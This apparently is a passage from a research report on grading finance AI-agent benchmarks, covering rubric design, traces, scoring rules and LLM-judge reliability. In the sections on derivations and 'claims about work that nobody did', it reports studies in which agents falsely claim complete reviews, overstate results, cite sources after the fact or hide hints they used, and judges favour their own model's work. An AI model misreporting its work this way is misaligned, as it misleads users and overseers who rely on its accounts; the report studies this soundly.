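Definition criteria account for 7.3% of BigFinanceBench's criteria and 5.8% of its points. They average about 1.9 points each, compared with 3.3 for Calculation and 1.4 for Retrieval. These figures understate how many points depend on definitions.

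One reason is that labeling criteria by their first verb misclassifies a definition here, as it did in the QVC rubric. The first ten Dayforce criteria all count as Retrieval, including one for recognizing that the stock-based pay adjustment contains no software amortization, though that criterion is about what the measure includes.

The other reason is that a wrong definition, like the wrong retention rate in the Udemy example, also loses the agent points on later steps. For example, a rubric might ask for Harrow's GAAP operating margin, and an agent might use the correct fiscal year but take adjusted operating income of $70 million and report a margin of 14.0%.

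| Criterion | Label | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defines the profit measure as GAAP operating income | Definition | 1 | Missed |
| Identifies operating income as $60 million | Retrieval | 3 | Missed |
| Identifies revenue as $500 million | Retrieval | 1 | Met |
| Calculates the margin as operating income divided by revenue | Calculation | 2 | Met |
| Calculates the margin as 12.0% | Calculation | 10 | Missed |

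The agent made one mistake, about the definition, and lost 14 of the 17 points. Only one of the lost points counts as Definition, while ten count as Calculation even though the agent divided correctly. Someone who saw only the scores by stage might try to improve the agent's arithmetic.

Wang and colleagues found that most agents calculate well once they have full marks for Retrieval and Definition, which suggests that many Calculation errors begin earlier. But this doesn't show that most lost Calculation points come from bad definitions, because a wrong number copied from the right line of a filing would affect later steps in the same way.

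Yang and colleagues offer better evidence on where errors begin. They took 300 failed runs, 100 from each of their three agents, and recorded only the first error in each:

| First error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Data | 87.7% |
| Formula | 8.6% |
| Calculation | 2.7% |
| Reporting the wrong result | 1.0% |

The first error was in the formula in about one in twelve failed runs. Definition errors may be somewhat more common than this, because the data category includes missing fields and figures from the wrong line of a table. An agent might choose the wrong line because it misread the page or because it misunderstood what the formula required.

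The 8.6% and the 5.8% measure different things, since one is a share of first errors and the other a share of available points. FinDeepIndicator tests standard indicators, for which models usually get the formula right, while many BigFinanceBench questions require the agent to adjust a company's own measure. Definition errors are probably more common in BigFinanceBench, but the scores by stage don't show by how much.

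Researchers could find out by recording the first error in BigFinanceBench runs too. Rogo has released 1,500 agent traces for its 50 public questions, five times as many runs as Yang and colleagues examined. For each failed run, a finance expert would have to decide whether the agent's first error was choosing the wrong measure or finding the wrong number for the right measure.

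## What the grader is shown: the answer, the trace or the executed program

Finding the first error in a run requires a record of the run, and benchmarks differ in how much of that record they give the grader. The judge in *FinFIRST* receives the question, the criteria and the agent's final response. The judges in BigFinanceBench also receive the reference answer and the visible trace. BuySideFlow's auditors read the program the agent wrote and records of its execution.

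| Evidence | An error it can reveal | An error it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Final response | A correct figure has no acceptable source | The agent cites a filing it never opened |
| Visible trace | The agent opened the 10-K for the wrong year | The figure came from the model's memory and not from the 10-K it opened |
| Executed program | The agent retrieved a disclosure date but did not apply it | The agent chose a rule because the model remembered what happened next |

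### What each record leaves out

*FinFIRST* found that 17.48% of correct answers lacked complete evidence, but it judged this from the final responses alone. Some of those agents may have found the right filing and failed to mention it. The benchmark counts tool calls (GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 62 per question and Claude Opus 5 averaged 24) but doesn't score them. Grading only the response is reasonable if the client will see nothing else, because a reviewer can't use a source that the agent found but left out.

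A trace can show how an agent searched. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (Galeone, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied the agent that the evaluation company Vals AI supplies with its finance benchmark. In one run, the agent opened a 10-K for fiscal 2024 although the one for fiscal 2025 was in the same search results. The judge that scored the runs read only final answers, so a separate program diagnosed failures from the traces.

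When several agents share the work, a trace can also show which one made a mistake. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared what each agent wrote with the material it had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the agents that wrote research notes made mistakes in 70.8% of sampled sentences, while the main agent did so in 30.9%. Yet 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the main agent. About 31% of those were statements that its material did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes. The method's labels matched human labels on 76% of 50 test sentences, so these percentages are approximate.

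Even a full trace may not link a number to its source. In BigFinanceBench's Udemy run, the agent saw the 97% retention rate in two places before entering 0.97 into Python. The trace does not show which one it relied on, and the harness did not record the agent's private reasoning.

*What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026) measures how much of the material retrieved in 54 research runs can be traced to the agent's first draft. It counts an item as traced if the item and the draft share an exact web address or at least 20 characters of matching text. Only 662 of 9,666 retrieved items (6.8%) met this test. The agents may have paraphrased many of the others, so the missing links do not show that they ignored the material.

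An executed program connects inputs to outputs more firmly than a trace does. In the BuySideFlow task about a fund manager, the trace would have shown a reader that the agent had retrieved the disclosure date, but only the final query showed that the agent had not used it. But a program covers only the work the agent did in code. That is most of the work in BuySideFlow, whereas the program in the Udemy example consists of three typed-in numbers and some arithmetic. Rerunning it confirms the arithmetic but not that annual recurring revenue was $527.2 million.

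### Derivations written after the answer

A language model generates the text of an explanation the same way it generates an answer. This process does not guarantee that the explanation describes how the model reached the answer.

Suppose an agent sees on a data website that Harrow Tools has an operating margin of 12.0%. It then opens the 10-K, finds $60 million of operating income and $500 million of revenue, writes out the division and cites the filing. Every line is correct, although the agent had its answer before it did the calculation. An agent that works backward like this may stop at the first figures that fit, and it could have stopped at Bell's $66 million and $550 million, which also give 12.0%.

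*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) makes a similar distinction for citations. A citation is correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful if the answer depended on that document. A model that learned the capital of Germany in training can write "Berlin" and cite any document that supports the answer. The citation checks in Deep FinResearch Bench and ICBCBench test only whether a citation is correct.

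Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether citations are faithful. A model first answered a question from five passages and cited one for each sentence. They then copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and asked the question again. The original source was still available, so a model that cited according to meaning should still have cited it. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

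The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9% of claims on four question sets. Three search agents trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better overall. The study could have detected a change of about seven percentage points, but not a small one. All four models have only about 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. The altered passage also contained part of the claim, so a moved citation could reflect careless reading instead of a source added afterward.

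Another test is to remove a document and check whether the answer or its citations change. *ProvenAI* (2026) does this, and separately measures whether the answer is correct and whether the citations match the expected documents. If an agent still reported Harrow's revenue as $500 million without the 10-K, it might have taken the figure from memory or another document. The test is hard to interpret when several documents contain the same number, because removing any one of them may change nothing.

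A model's stated reasoning can omit information the model used to reach its answer. To test for this, researchers often add a hint to a question and, if the model uses it, check whether the stated reasoning mentions it. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models disclosed hints in 1–20% of cases, while a 2026 study by Young found that 12 open-weight models were faithful 39.7% to 89.9% of the time. The wide range suggests that the result depends heavily on the model and the test.

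*Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If research agents behaved similarly, they would be least likely to mention a shortcut when it gave them the right answer. Adding private reasoning to BigFinanceBench's traces would therefore not necessarily give judges a reliable account of where each figure came from.

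### Claims about work that nobody did

Ruiz's answer about Harrow assumed that the filed figures were still valid because no later 8-K had withdrawn them. An agent could write the same sentence without looking for an 8-K, and a judge who saw only the final response could not tell whether it had looked.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured this kind of false report outside finance. They gave 12 models tasks that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service. They used the tool records to work out which files each agent had read, and leniently counted a file as read if the records showed even one line found only in that file.

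Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose the gap. Agents that made the false claim missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, so the rates may be lower in ordinary work.

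A report can also mislead when it is based on actions the agent actually took. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes reports in which agents claim a broader result than their actions established. In finance, an agent might search for "Harrow restatement", find nothing, and report that Harrow has never restated its accounts.

### Repeating the work or knowing what happened

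For many purposes, a client only needs an answer that another analyst can re-perform. This requires a sound written derivation with the right document, period, definition, assumptions and arithmetic, but the agent can write it before or after settling on the answer. A lender who wants Harrow's margin for one year can check Ruiz's figures and ignore how Ruiz found them.

A true account of what the agent did is a separate requirement from a working calculation, and it includes failed searches and evidence the agent set aside. If an agent found two revenue figures and mentioned only one, its written calculation might still work, but its account would be incomplete. The PCAOB's documentation rules cover both requirements. The account matters most to someone deciding whether to trust the agent with future questions, since a method that worked once by luck may not work again.

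*FinFIRST* mostly grades the written derivation. BigFinanceBench uses a record of the run, but most of its criteria cover values and formulas that a sound written derivation could also supply. A few cover what the agent did, such as the Dayforce criterion, which gives the agent credit for concluding that it must search further.

A drawback of grading the trace is that an agent can earn points for work the client might never see. In the Udemy run, the agent could have sent the client only "1.74%", left the derivation in the log, and still kept 27 of the 32 points.

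Giving the client the log would help, but possibly not much. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that logs and citations record actions and references without connecting each claim to its evidence. It proposes measuring audit effort, including whether a person can verify the result faster than redo the work. If the trace is full of abandoned searches, checking it could easily take as long as redoing the work.

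### Runs that ended without a final tool call

A BigFinanceBench run ends when the agent submits an answer with the tool provided, uses up its 50 steps, or writes text without calling a tool. In the last case, the harness records the text as the answer. This happened in 83% of Gemma 4 31B's runs and 46% of GPT-5.4 Mini's. Wang and colleagues say these runs skip the workflow and attribute the answers to the models' prior knowledge.

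The stop state describes how a run ended, so it doesn't establish on its own how the agent produced its answer. An agent that searched for an hour and then wrote its answer as plain text could get the same label as one that answered immediately from memory.

Gemma's scores suggest that many of these runs did include some research. It earned 34.7% of the rubric credit overall. If the 17% of runs that ended differently scored 58.8%, the best model's average, they would contribute about 10 percentage points, and the other runs would have to average about 30% to make up the rest. An agent can earn some points without research, for example by stating a formula, but 30% would be surprisingly high on questions that require exact figures from filings.

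Wang and colleagues also say that skipping the workflow explains why these two models score much lower on final-answer accuracy than on the rubric. But the gap is 13.9 percentage points for Gemma and 15.7 for GPT-5.4 Mini, compared with an average of about 16 across all ten models. The published traces should include 150 runs by each model, so counting the tool calls before the final text could settle the question.

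By contrast, Kimi K2.6 used up its 50 steps without submitting an answer in 33% of runs, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 34%. A judge that sees only submitted answers would have nothing to grade in those runs, but one that sees the trace can give credit for figures the agent found.

### The same decision by different paths

An agent can also take different steps each time it answers the same question. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran two models three times each on 100 invented cases, half about suspicious transactions and half about errors in financial data. In each case, the agent chose one of three decisions, for example to dismiss, investigate or escalate an alert.

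The table shows the average share of repeats that matched the most common result for that case. The lowest possible score is 33%, which occurs when all three repeats differ. The results cover the 570 of 600 runs that belonged to complete sets of three.

| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Names of the tools, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
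| Names, inputs and results of the tool calls, in order | 51.5% | 45.0% |

Galeone and colleagues cite 67–69% as agreement on "exact tool paths", but this figure covers only tool names. When inputs and results are included, agreement falls to 45–52%. Some gap between agreement on decisions and agreement on paths is inevitable, because there are only three possible decisions and a huge number of possible paths.

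Many of the differences may be harmless. In an older set of runs, Khatchadourian found 627 groups of repeated runs in which the agent always made the same decision. The sequence of tool names varied in 122 of those groups. Only the order changed in 17, and in 58 the agent used the same tools a different number of times. The other 47 involved different tools, which is more likely to matter, although the records don't show which tools each case required. Khatchadourian's earlier *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), which shares some of these records, notes that changing the order of independent lookups may not affect what the agent learns.

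Matching tool names can also hide differences in the evidence behind a decision. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and escalated the problem in all three runs. In the last two runs, its search for earlier fixes found a record of 50 cases that people had resolved by escalating them. In the first run, it searched for a different term, found nothing, and escalated without that evidence.

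An analyst may reasonably open Harrow's earnings release before or after its 10-K. A rule that required one exact path would fail many runs for differences like this, which do not affect the quality of the work. BigFinanceBench largely avoids the problem by grading values and formulas regardless of their order.

Graders shouldn't ignore the path completely either. In seven identical runs on a question about Amazon, the agent that Galeone and colleagues studied opened a filing for the wrong period six times. It also did so in some runs on questions about three other companies. A better rule would require the agent to have certain evidence before it answers, such as the 10-K for the stated year, but let it search in any order.

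Such a rule works only if the trace is complete. Khatchadourian took 48 runs in which repeats agreed perfectly and deleted the first tool call from every record in one version and all the calls in another. The altered records still agreed perfectly. A check for required tools detected the deletions in only 24 of the 48 records, because the other cases did not require any tools. Comparing the records with a separate log, written as each tool finished, detected all 48. Without a similar check, a grader could penalize an agent for skipping a step that it carried out but the software failed to record.

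## How marks become a score

After a grader has marked every criterion, benchmark designers combine the marks into a score for each question, then combine those scores into an overall score. Their choices at either stage can change which agent scores highest.

### Four scores for one question

Suppose a question has n criteria. Criterion i is worth wᵢ points, and its mark zᵢ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The symbol Σ means the sum over all the criteria.

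| Score | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Share of criteria met | Criteria met, divided by the number of criteria | Σzᵢ ÷ n |
| Point-weighted score | Points earned, divided by points available | Σwᵢzᵢ ÷ Σwᵢ |
| Strict pass | 1 if the response meets every criterion, otherwise 0 | z₁ × z₂ × … × zₙ |
| Gated partial credit | The point-weighted score if the response passes every gate, otherwise 0 | g × (Σwᵢzᵢ ÷ Σwᵢ), where g is 1 if the response passes every gate and 0 if it fails any |

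*FinFIRST* reports all of these except gated partial credit, which is the main score in version 2 of Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026), a benchmark of questions about company filings. Vals AI weights each check by severity and labels some checks as dealbreakers, meaning facts or numbers that a satisfactory answer must contain. A response that fails any dealbreaker scores zero on the question. If it passes all of them but misses some minor checks, it gets partial credit.

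Vals AI also reports strict pass, which it calls All-Pass. With the same criteria and weights, strict pass cannot exceed gated partial credit, which cannot exceed the point-weighted score. By October 2026, the best model on version 2 had reached 65.40% in gated partial credit. Vals AI gives the best strict-pass result as 50.88% in one place and 55.79% in another.

### Meta's advertising revenue

One *FinFIRST* question asks for Meta's 2025 advertising revenue in the United States and Canada as a percentage of US social media advertising revenue. (Only the first figure includes Canada, so the result is not quite a market share.) The reference answer adds Meta's four quarterly figures and divides by the total in an industry report by IAB and PwC:

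- 18.259 + 20.045 + 21.331 + 25.643 = $85.278 billion
- 85.278 ÷ 117.70 = 72.45%

Two hypothetical agents attempt the question. Agent A names both sources but copies the third-quarter figure as $23.131 billion instead of $21.331 billion. It then adds and divides correctly, and reports 73.98%. Agent B gets every figure and calculation right but names neither source.

| Criterion | Points | Agent A | Agent B |
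|---|---|---|---|
| Names Meta's official 2025 disclosures | 10 | Met | Missed |
| Names the IAB/PwC report for 2025 | 10 | Met | Missed |
| Gives Meta's four quarterly figures | 30 | Missed | Met |
| Gives the US social media total as $117.70 billion | 20 | Met | Met |
| Adds the quarters to get $85.278 billion | 10 | Missed | Met |
| Divides to get 72.45% | 10 | Missed | Met |
| Reports 72.45% as the final answer | 10 | Missed | Met |

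The same marks produce very different scores:

| Score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of criteria met | 42.9% (3 of 7) | 71.4% (5 of 7) |
| Point-weighted score | 40% | 80% |
| Strict pass | 0 | 0 |
| Partial credit with a gate on the final number | 0 | 80% |
| Partial credit with a gate on both sources | 40% | 0 |

Strict pass gives both agents the same score, and the two gates rank them in opposite orders. A client who needs the number today would want B's answer. A's answer is wrong, but a reviewer who opens the documents it names can find the misread quarter. The gate on sources is arguably too harsh on B, since the question names the documents to use. The gate would be easier to defend if the question let the agent choose its sources.

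The scores also depend on how the rubric's writer divided the work into criteria. Agent A copied three of the four quarters correctly but got no points for them, because one 30-point criterion covers all four. If the writer had split it into four criteria of 7.5 points each, A would have scored 62.5% of the points and met 6 of 10 criteria for the same response.

### Averaging questions or pooling points

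The largest rubric in BigFinanceBench has 472 points, while the Udemy question has 32. Suppose an agent earns full marks on Udemy and none on the larger question. Averaging the two question scores gives 50%. Pooling the points gives 32 ÷ 504, or 6.3%. If question q has W points available and the agent earns E of them, the formulas for a benchmark of Q questions are:

average by question = Σ(E_q ÷ W_q) ÷ Q

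pooled score = ΣE_q ÷ ΣW_q

Wang and colleagues score each question separately, then average the scores. Their questions have 39.1 points on average, and pooling the points would give the largest question about twelve times the influence of a typical one. That might be reasonable if points measured the amount of work, but each writer chose the weights for a single question, and nobody set a common scale.

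*FinFIRST* gives every question 100 points, so averaging the question scores and pooling the points produce the same point-weighted score. It also reports the share of all 701 criteria met, where a question with seven criteria counts for more than one with three. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 nearly tie on points, but Kimi K3 meets 84.45% of the criteria and GLM-5.3 meets 79.32%.

Three leading models on BigFinanceBench also change places with the scoring rule:

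| Model | Point-weighted score | Share of criteria met | Final-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 65.3% | 44.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 66.6% | 41.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.5% | 67.3% | 38.4% |

The order by criteria met is the reverse of the order by final answers. The gaps are small, and Wang and colleagues give margins of error of two to three points, so none of these rankings is secure. The difference between the two scoring methods is clearer: all ten models they tested score higher by criteria met than by points earned, by 4.6 to 8.8 percentage points. Final answers carry many points and agents often get them wrong, while many of the easier lookups carry only one point.

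Designers also have to decide how to score missing answers. *FinFIRST* gives them zero, which affected GPT-5.6 Sol on six questions and Claude Opus 5 on one. With these zeros included, Claude leads on points by 87.61% to 85.92%. Without the missing answers, GPT-5.6 Sol would lead by about 90.3% to 88.3%, although the questions it failed to answer may have been harder than average. Zero is the right mark for a client who receives nothing, but it is less informative for a researcher who wants to know how well the model works when the software doesn't fail.

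### One misread number, sixty points lost

Agent A made one mistake and lost 60 points: 30 for the quarterly figures and 10 each for the sum, the division and the final answer. The judge in *FinFIRST* must mark each criterion independently against the numbers in the rubric, so it cannot give A credit for correctly adding a wrong figure.

Claude Opus 5 met 87.59% of the benchmark's criteria, and it met every criterion on 69.11% of questions. Questions have 5.7 criteria on average. If its failures had been spread at random, it would have met every criterion on about 47% of questions of that length (0.8759 to the power 5.7). Its failures cluster in certain questions, probably because one error can fail several criteria and because some questions are harder than others.

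An agent can make an early error and still earn the points for its final answer. One BigFinanceBench question asks what Spotify's executives would receive in a buyout. The answer is $23.7 billion, including $23.3 billion for the founder, Daniel Ek. The rubric accepts totals within 1%, or about $237 million. An agent that puts another executive's $223.7 million payout $100 million too low would lose 2 of the rubric's 31 points but could still earn the points for the total.

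Carry-forward credit would reduce the repeated penalty. The grader would check A's later steps against the figures A actually used:

- 18.259 + 20.045 + 23.131 + 25.643 = 87.078
- 87.078 ÷ 117.70 = 73.98%

The sum and the division are both correct, so A would earn the points for them, and its score would rise from 40 to 60. The final answer would still fail, because the client receives a wrong number whatever the cause.

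This method is harder to apply because the grader has to know the earlier figures and recalculate from them. That conflicts with Wang and colleagues' requirement that each criterion make sense without the others, and it suits a program better than an LLM judge. The method can also give too much credit. An agent that invents its inputs could earn credit for adding them up, and one that wrongly skips an adjustment has fewer calculations in which to make mistakes.

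An option that takes less work is to mark the formula separately from the value, as the Udemy rubric does for two of its steps. If the Meta rubric gave 5 points for dividing the right two quantities and 5 for the result, A would earn 45 points instead of 40.

Lee and colleagues use software to check that a rubric doesn't score the same thing twice, and they require more than half of the points to go to outcomes, such as the answers the question asks for. In their QVC rubric, the two debt ratios and the earnings figure in the denominator originally had 25 points each. The software raised each ratio to 30 points and cut the earnings figure to 15. If both ratios use that figure, an answer that gets it wrong loses 75 points in either version, so removing duplicate criteria doesn't stop one error from losing points on several criteria that depend on one another.

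It is also possible to leave the score alone and correct only the diagnosis, as Wang and colleagues did for Calculation. In runs with full marks for Retrieval and Definition, nine models scored between 84.1% and 87.6% on Calculation, although their overall scores range from 34.7% to 58.8%. (They left out GPT-5.4 Mini, which had few such runs.) Weaker models might reach this stage mainly on easier questions, so the researchers also fitted a simple model that compares agents on the same questions:

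calculation score = question effect + model effect + error

Once the inputs are right, the choice of question matters far more than the choice among these nine models. The model effects spanned 5.1 percentage points, while the middle 80% of question effects spanned 49.7.

### Zero before the marking starts

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, April 2026) applies a gate before marking anything else. The benchmark, which shares its name with a separate one for investment research, tests agents that can operate a computer desktop. Each of its 25 tasks asks for a complete spreadsheet model, such as a company valuation or a set of linked financial forecasts. Finance professionals who did ten of the tasks took 18.3 hours on average.

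One rubric covers leveraged buyouts, in which the buyer borrows much of the purchase price. The whole submission gets zero if the agent used the wrong filing or fiscal period, mixed periods or accounting bases, or confused the fiscal year with the calendar year. Bell's answer about Harrow Tools would get zero for the last error alone. Krumdick and colleagues also intend their gates to reject spreadsheets that contain typed-in values but no formulas, partly because experts need more than two and a half hours to grade a task.

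Submissions that pass the gate receive graduated marks instead of a simple yes or no. The scale for historical figures, slightly simplified, is:

| Accuracy of historical figures | Points |
|---|---|
| Every value matches the filings | 50 |
| Immaterial differences in minor items | 40 |
| Material errors in minor items, or many small differences | 20 |
| Material errors in core items such as revenue | 10 |
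| Errors so systematic that someone must extract much of the data again | 0 |

Krumdick and colleagues set the penalties by how much work a mistake would take to fix. Many later items test whether formulas are correct and properly linked, without requiring a particular result. One wrong revenue figure could therefore lose 40 points but leave most of the marks for later steps intact. A reviewer could correct the cell, and the formulas would update the rest.

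It is less clear which errors trigger the gate. The same rubric gives 5 of 30 points to a calculation of the company's total value that takes major components from the wrong period, yet a wrong period is also grounds for an automatic zero. The grader has to decide whether the mistake is confined to one part of the spreadsheet or undermines all of it.

Krumdick and colleagues do not apply the gate in their published averages either. They print in red the ungated score of any submission that failed the gate, and include that score in the average. On average, experts gave the human-built models 77.2%, GPT-5.4's 70.9% and Claude Opus 4.6's 61.8%. Replacing one score of 70% with zero would lower a ten-task average by seven points, more than the 6.3-point gap between the humans and GPT-5.4.

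The graders also recorded whether rebuilding each spreadsheet from scratch would be quicker than repairing it, which may be more helpful to somebody deciding whether to use these agents. Rebuilding would be quicker for one of the ten human-built spreadsheets, two of GPT-5.4's and six of Claude Opus 4.6's.

### Choosing a score for a purpose

Two of the analysts who reviewed rubrics for Lee and colleagues disagreed about partial credit. One objected that an answer to a question about Duolingo's market could stop halfway, give the user nothing meaningful, and still earn half the points. The other valued marks for each step because one error then "doesn't wipe out the rest of the answer". Both views are reasonable, but they suit different purposes.

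The point-weighted score, averaged by question, is usually best for comparing models. It gives more credit for the steps that experts consider important, and it can separate two agents that both fall short of a perfect answer. Strict pass discards the step weights and partial credit, and it is noisier on a small benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol leads Claude Opus 5 on *FinFIRST* by 88 strict passes to 85, but with 123 questions each pass rate has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a three-question lead is weak evidence.

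A developer looking for faults needs the marks on individual criteria, preferably with each later step judged on the inputs the agent actually used. Gates are unhelpful for this because they give many different failures the same score of zero.

An average score can hide how often an agent's work is complete, so deciding whether to use the agent requires a stricter measure. In *FinFIRST*, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 76.75% of the points and GLM-5.3-Flash scored 76.64%. But Gemini met every criterion on only 55 questions, compared with 70 for GLM, probably in large part because Gemini more often failed to name an acceptable source.

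Strict pass works for this purpose only if every criterion is essential. The Dayforce rubric gives 1 of its 91 points for identifying the company's ticker symbol, and under strict pass that point would matter as much as the final answer. Longer rubrics are also harder to pass. An agent with a 95% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would pass 70% of questions with seven criteria but only 51% of those with thirteen.

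A gate avoids both problems if its designers choose the essential criteria well. They also have to set the tolerance carefully, because a small numerical difference can reduce the score for the whole question to zero. Vals AI describes a valuation by GPT-5.4 Nano whose figures were close to the targets but not close enough to earn credit. Whether such an answer deserves zero depends on what the client will do with it. A difference that hardly matters in a rough valuation could matter a great deal in a test of whether a borrower has broken a loan agreement.

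Firms can use some of the benchmark's gates in everyday work. A reviewer can reject an answer that names no source or covers the wrong fiscal year before checking the arithmetic. Applying a gate on the final number would require redoing the research, because a new question has no reference answer.

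## How far the marks can be trusted

Under strict pass or a gate, one wrong mark can make an agent fail a whole question, so the error rate of the marks matters. Errors can come from the judge, the rubric, or chance differences between runs.

### One model, first or third

BigFinanceBench uses two LLM judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, and averages their marks. The judges nearly always agree on whether a final answer is correct. Cohen's kappa between them ranges from 0.952 to 0.973 across the ten models, and their final-answer accuracy figures differ by less than 1.3 percentage points for each model.

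They agree less on rubric credit. The Claude judge gives GPT-5.5 5.3 points more than the Gemini judge does, but gives Claude Opus 4.7 only 1.9 more and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 0.9 more. Wang and colleagues publish these gaps and the averages, which together imply roughly the following scores:

| Model | Gemini judge | Claude judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.2% | 61.5% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.9% | 59.8% | 58.8% |
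| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.1% | 59.0% | 58.5% |

GPT-5.5 ranks third with one judge and first with the other, probably because a trace leaves more to interpret than a final answer, which is one number to compare with a reference. In the Udemy run, for example, a lenient judge might have given credit for the $511.38 million figure even if the agent had never written it out.

Averaging the two judges' scores makes the ranking less dependent on either judge, but it also hides their disagreement. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), a paper on testing language models in finance, recommends sending cases of high disagreement to an expert instead of averaging the scores. Wang and colleagues checked samples by hand but don't report how often experts agreed with the judges.

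### Comparing judges with experts

*FinFIRST* does report such a comparison. Eight finance experts marked 50 sampled responses and settled their differences, and the benchmark's judge, GLM-5.1, agreed with the result at a kappa of 0.816. The formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

On average, the 15 models met 77% of the criteria. Two graders who each passed 77% at random would agree about 65% of the time, so a kappa of 0.816 means that the judge and the experts agreed on roughly 93% of marks and differed on about one in 15. If the disagreements were spread evenly, nearly a third of questions would contain at least one. Such disagreements matter more for strict pass than for partial credit.

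A high rate of agreement between two graders can be mostly due to chance. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares an LLM judge with an automatic check of whether an agent's answer is grounded in its trace. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09. The judge passed 6.4% of the answers and the check passed 20.9%. Because both rejected most answers, they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance.

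Experts also disagree with one another. In *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) had three financial analysts and three LLM judges mark the same 4,052 items about research reports. On average, two analysts agreed on 81.1% of items (kappa 0.622), while an analyst and a judge agreed on 84.8% (0.694). The majority marks of the two groups matched on 90.4%. Li and colleagues found that judges on ICBCBench agreed with experts about which of two reports was better in 72.9% of comparisons, slightly more often than experts agreed with one another. Neither result shows that the judges are better than the experts, because neither study had an independent record of the right marks.

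Judges seem to do best when a criterion leaves little to interpret. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), which grades both the steps and the results of agents' work, the judge matched people on 96% of 941 decisions. Krumdick and colleagues gave their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tools for reading spreadsheets and searching SEC filings. Its scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.20 with a rough scoring guide and at 0.62 with the detailed rubric. Even with the rubric, it consistently rated the agents' spreadsheets higher than the experts did.

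### Favorable mistakes

Judges in other fields also sometimes give scores that are too high. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a judge and human raters agreed on 91.8% of 1,080 rubric items. When they disagreed, the judge most often gave full marks where a person gave half.

Judges can also favor their own model's work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test, and looked only at criteria that a response had failed. Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass a response if they had written it themselves. In the most extreme case, GPT-5 marked 97% of criteria correctly when judging code, but was 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in code by unrelated models.

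On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, judges' bias toward their own answers changed some models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 gave itself about four extra points, while the Llama judges showed no clear bias. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Self-preference matters for *FinFIRST* because GLM-5.1 is the only judge and three of the 15 ranked models are also GLM models. GLM-5.3-Flash's lead over Gemini 3.7 Flash, 70 strict passes to 55, is based entirely on a GLM judge's marks. The published kappa doesn't separate GLM responses from the others, so it can't show whether favoritism contributed to that lead. Krumdick and colleagues left Sonnet 4.6 out of one analysis because they found significant bias when it judged its own work. In BigFinanceBench, both judges come from model families that the benchmark ranks,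 but the Claude judge gave its unusually high marks to GPT-5.5, which simple self-preference would not explain.

Fluent writing can also hide weak work. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes language models taking a Polish legal qualifying exam. One human examiner said the AI's work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully", and an LLM judge's grades differed substantially from the examiners'. Length can have a similar effect. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists, among the biases to test for, a preference for the longer of two agent traces even when the extra steps add nothing. Both problems are less likely when a criterion requires a specific figure, such as $500 million, than when it requires a sound explanation.

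### Why agreement is not correctness

The QVC rubric contains a wrong earnings figure, so two judges who applied it perfectly would both withhold points from a correct answer, and their kappa would be 1. High agreement shows that the judges read the rubric the same way, but it can't reveal a mistake in the rubric or one that both judges make.

Judges share many of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses in cases where the right choice was known. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time. But all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, Hossain and colleagues estimate the number of independent judges that would provide the same information:

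effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For these three, r was 0.56, so the effective number of independent judges was 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. Adding weaker open-weight models made the panel's errors more independent, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone.

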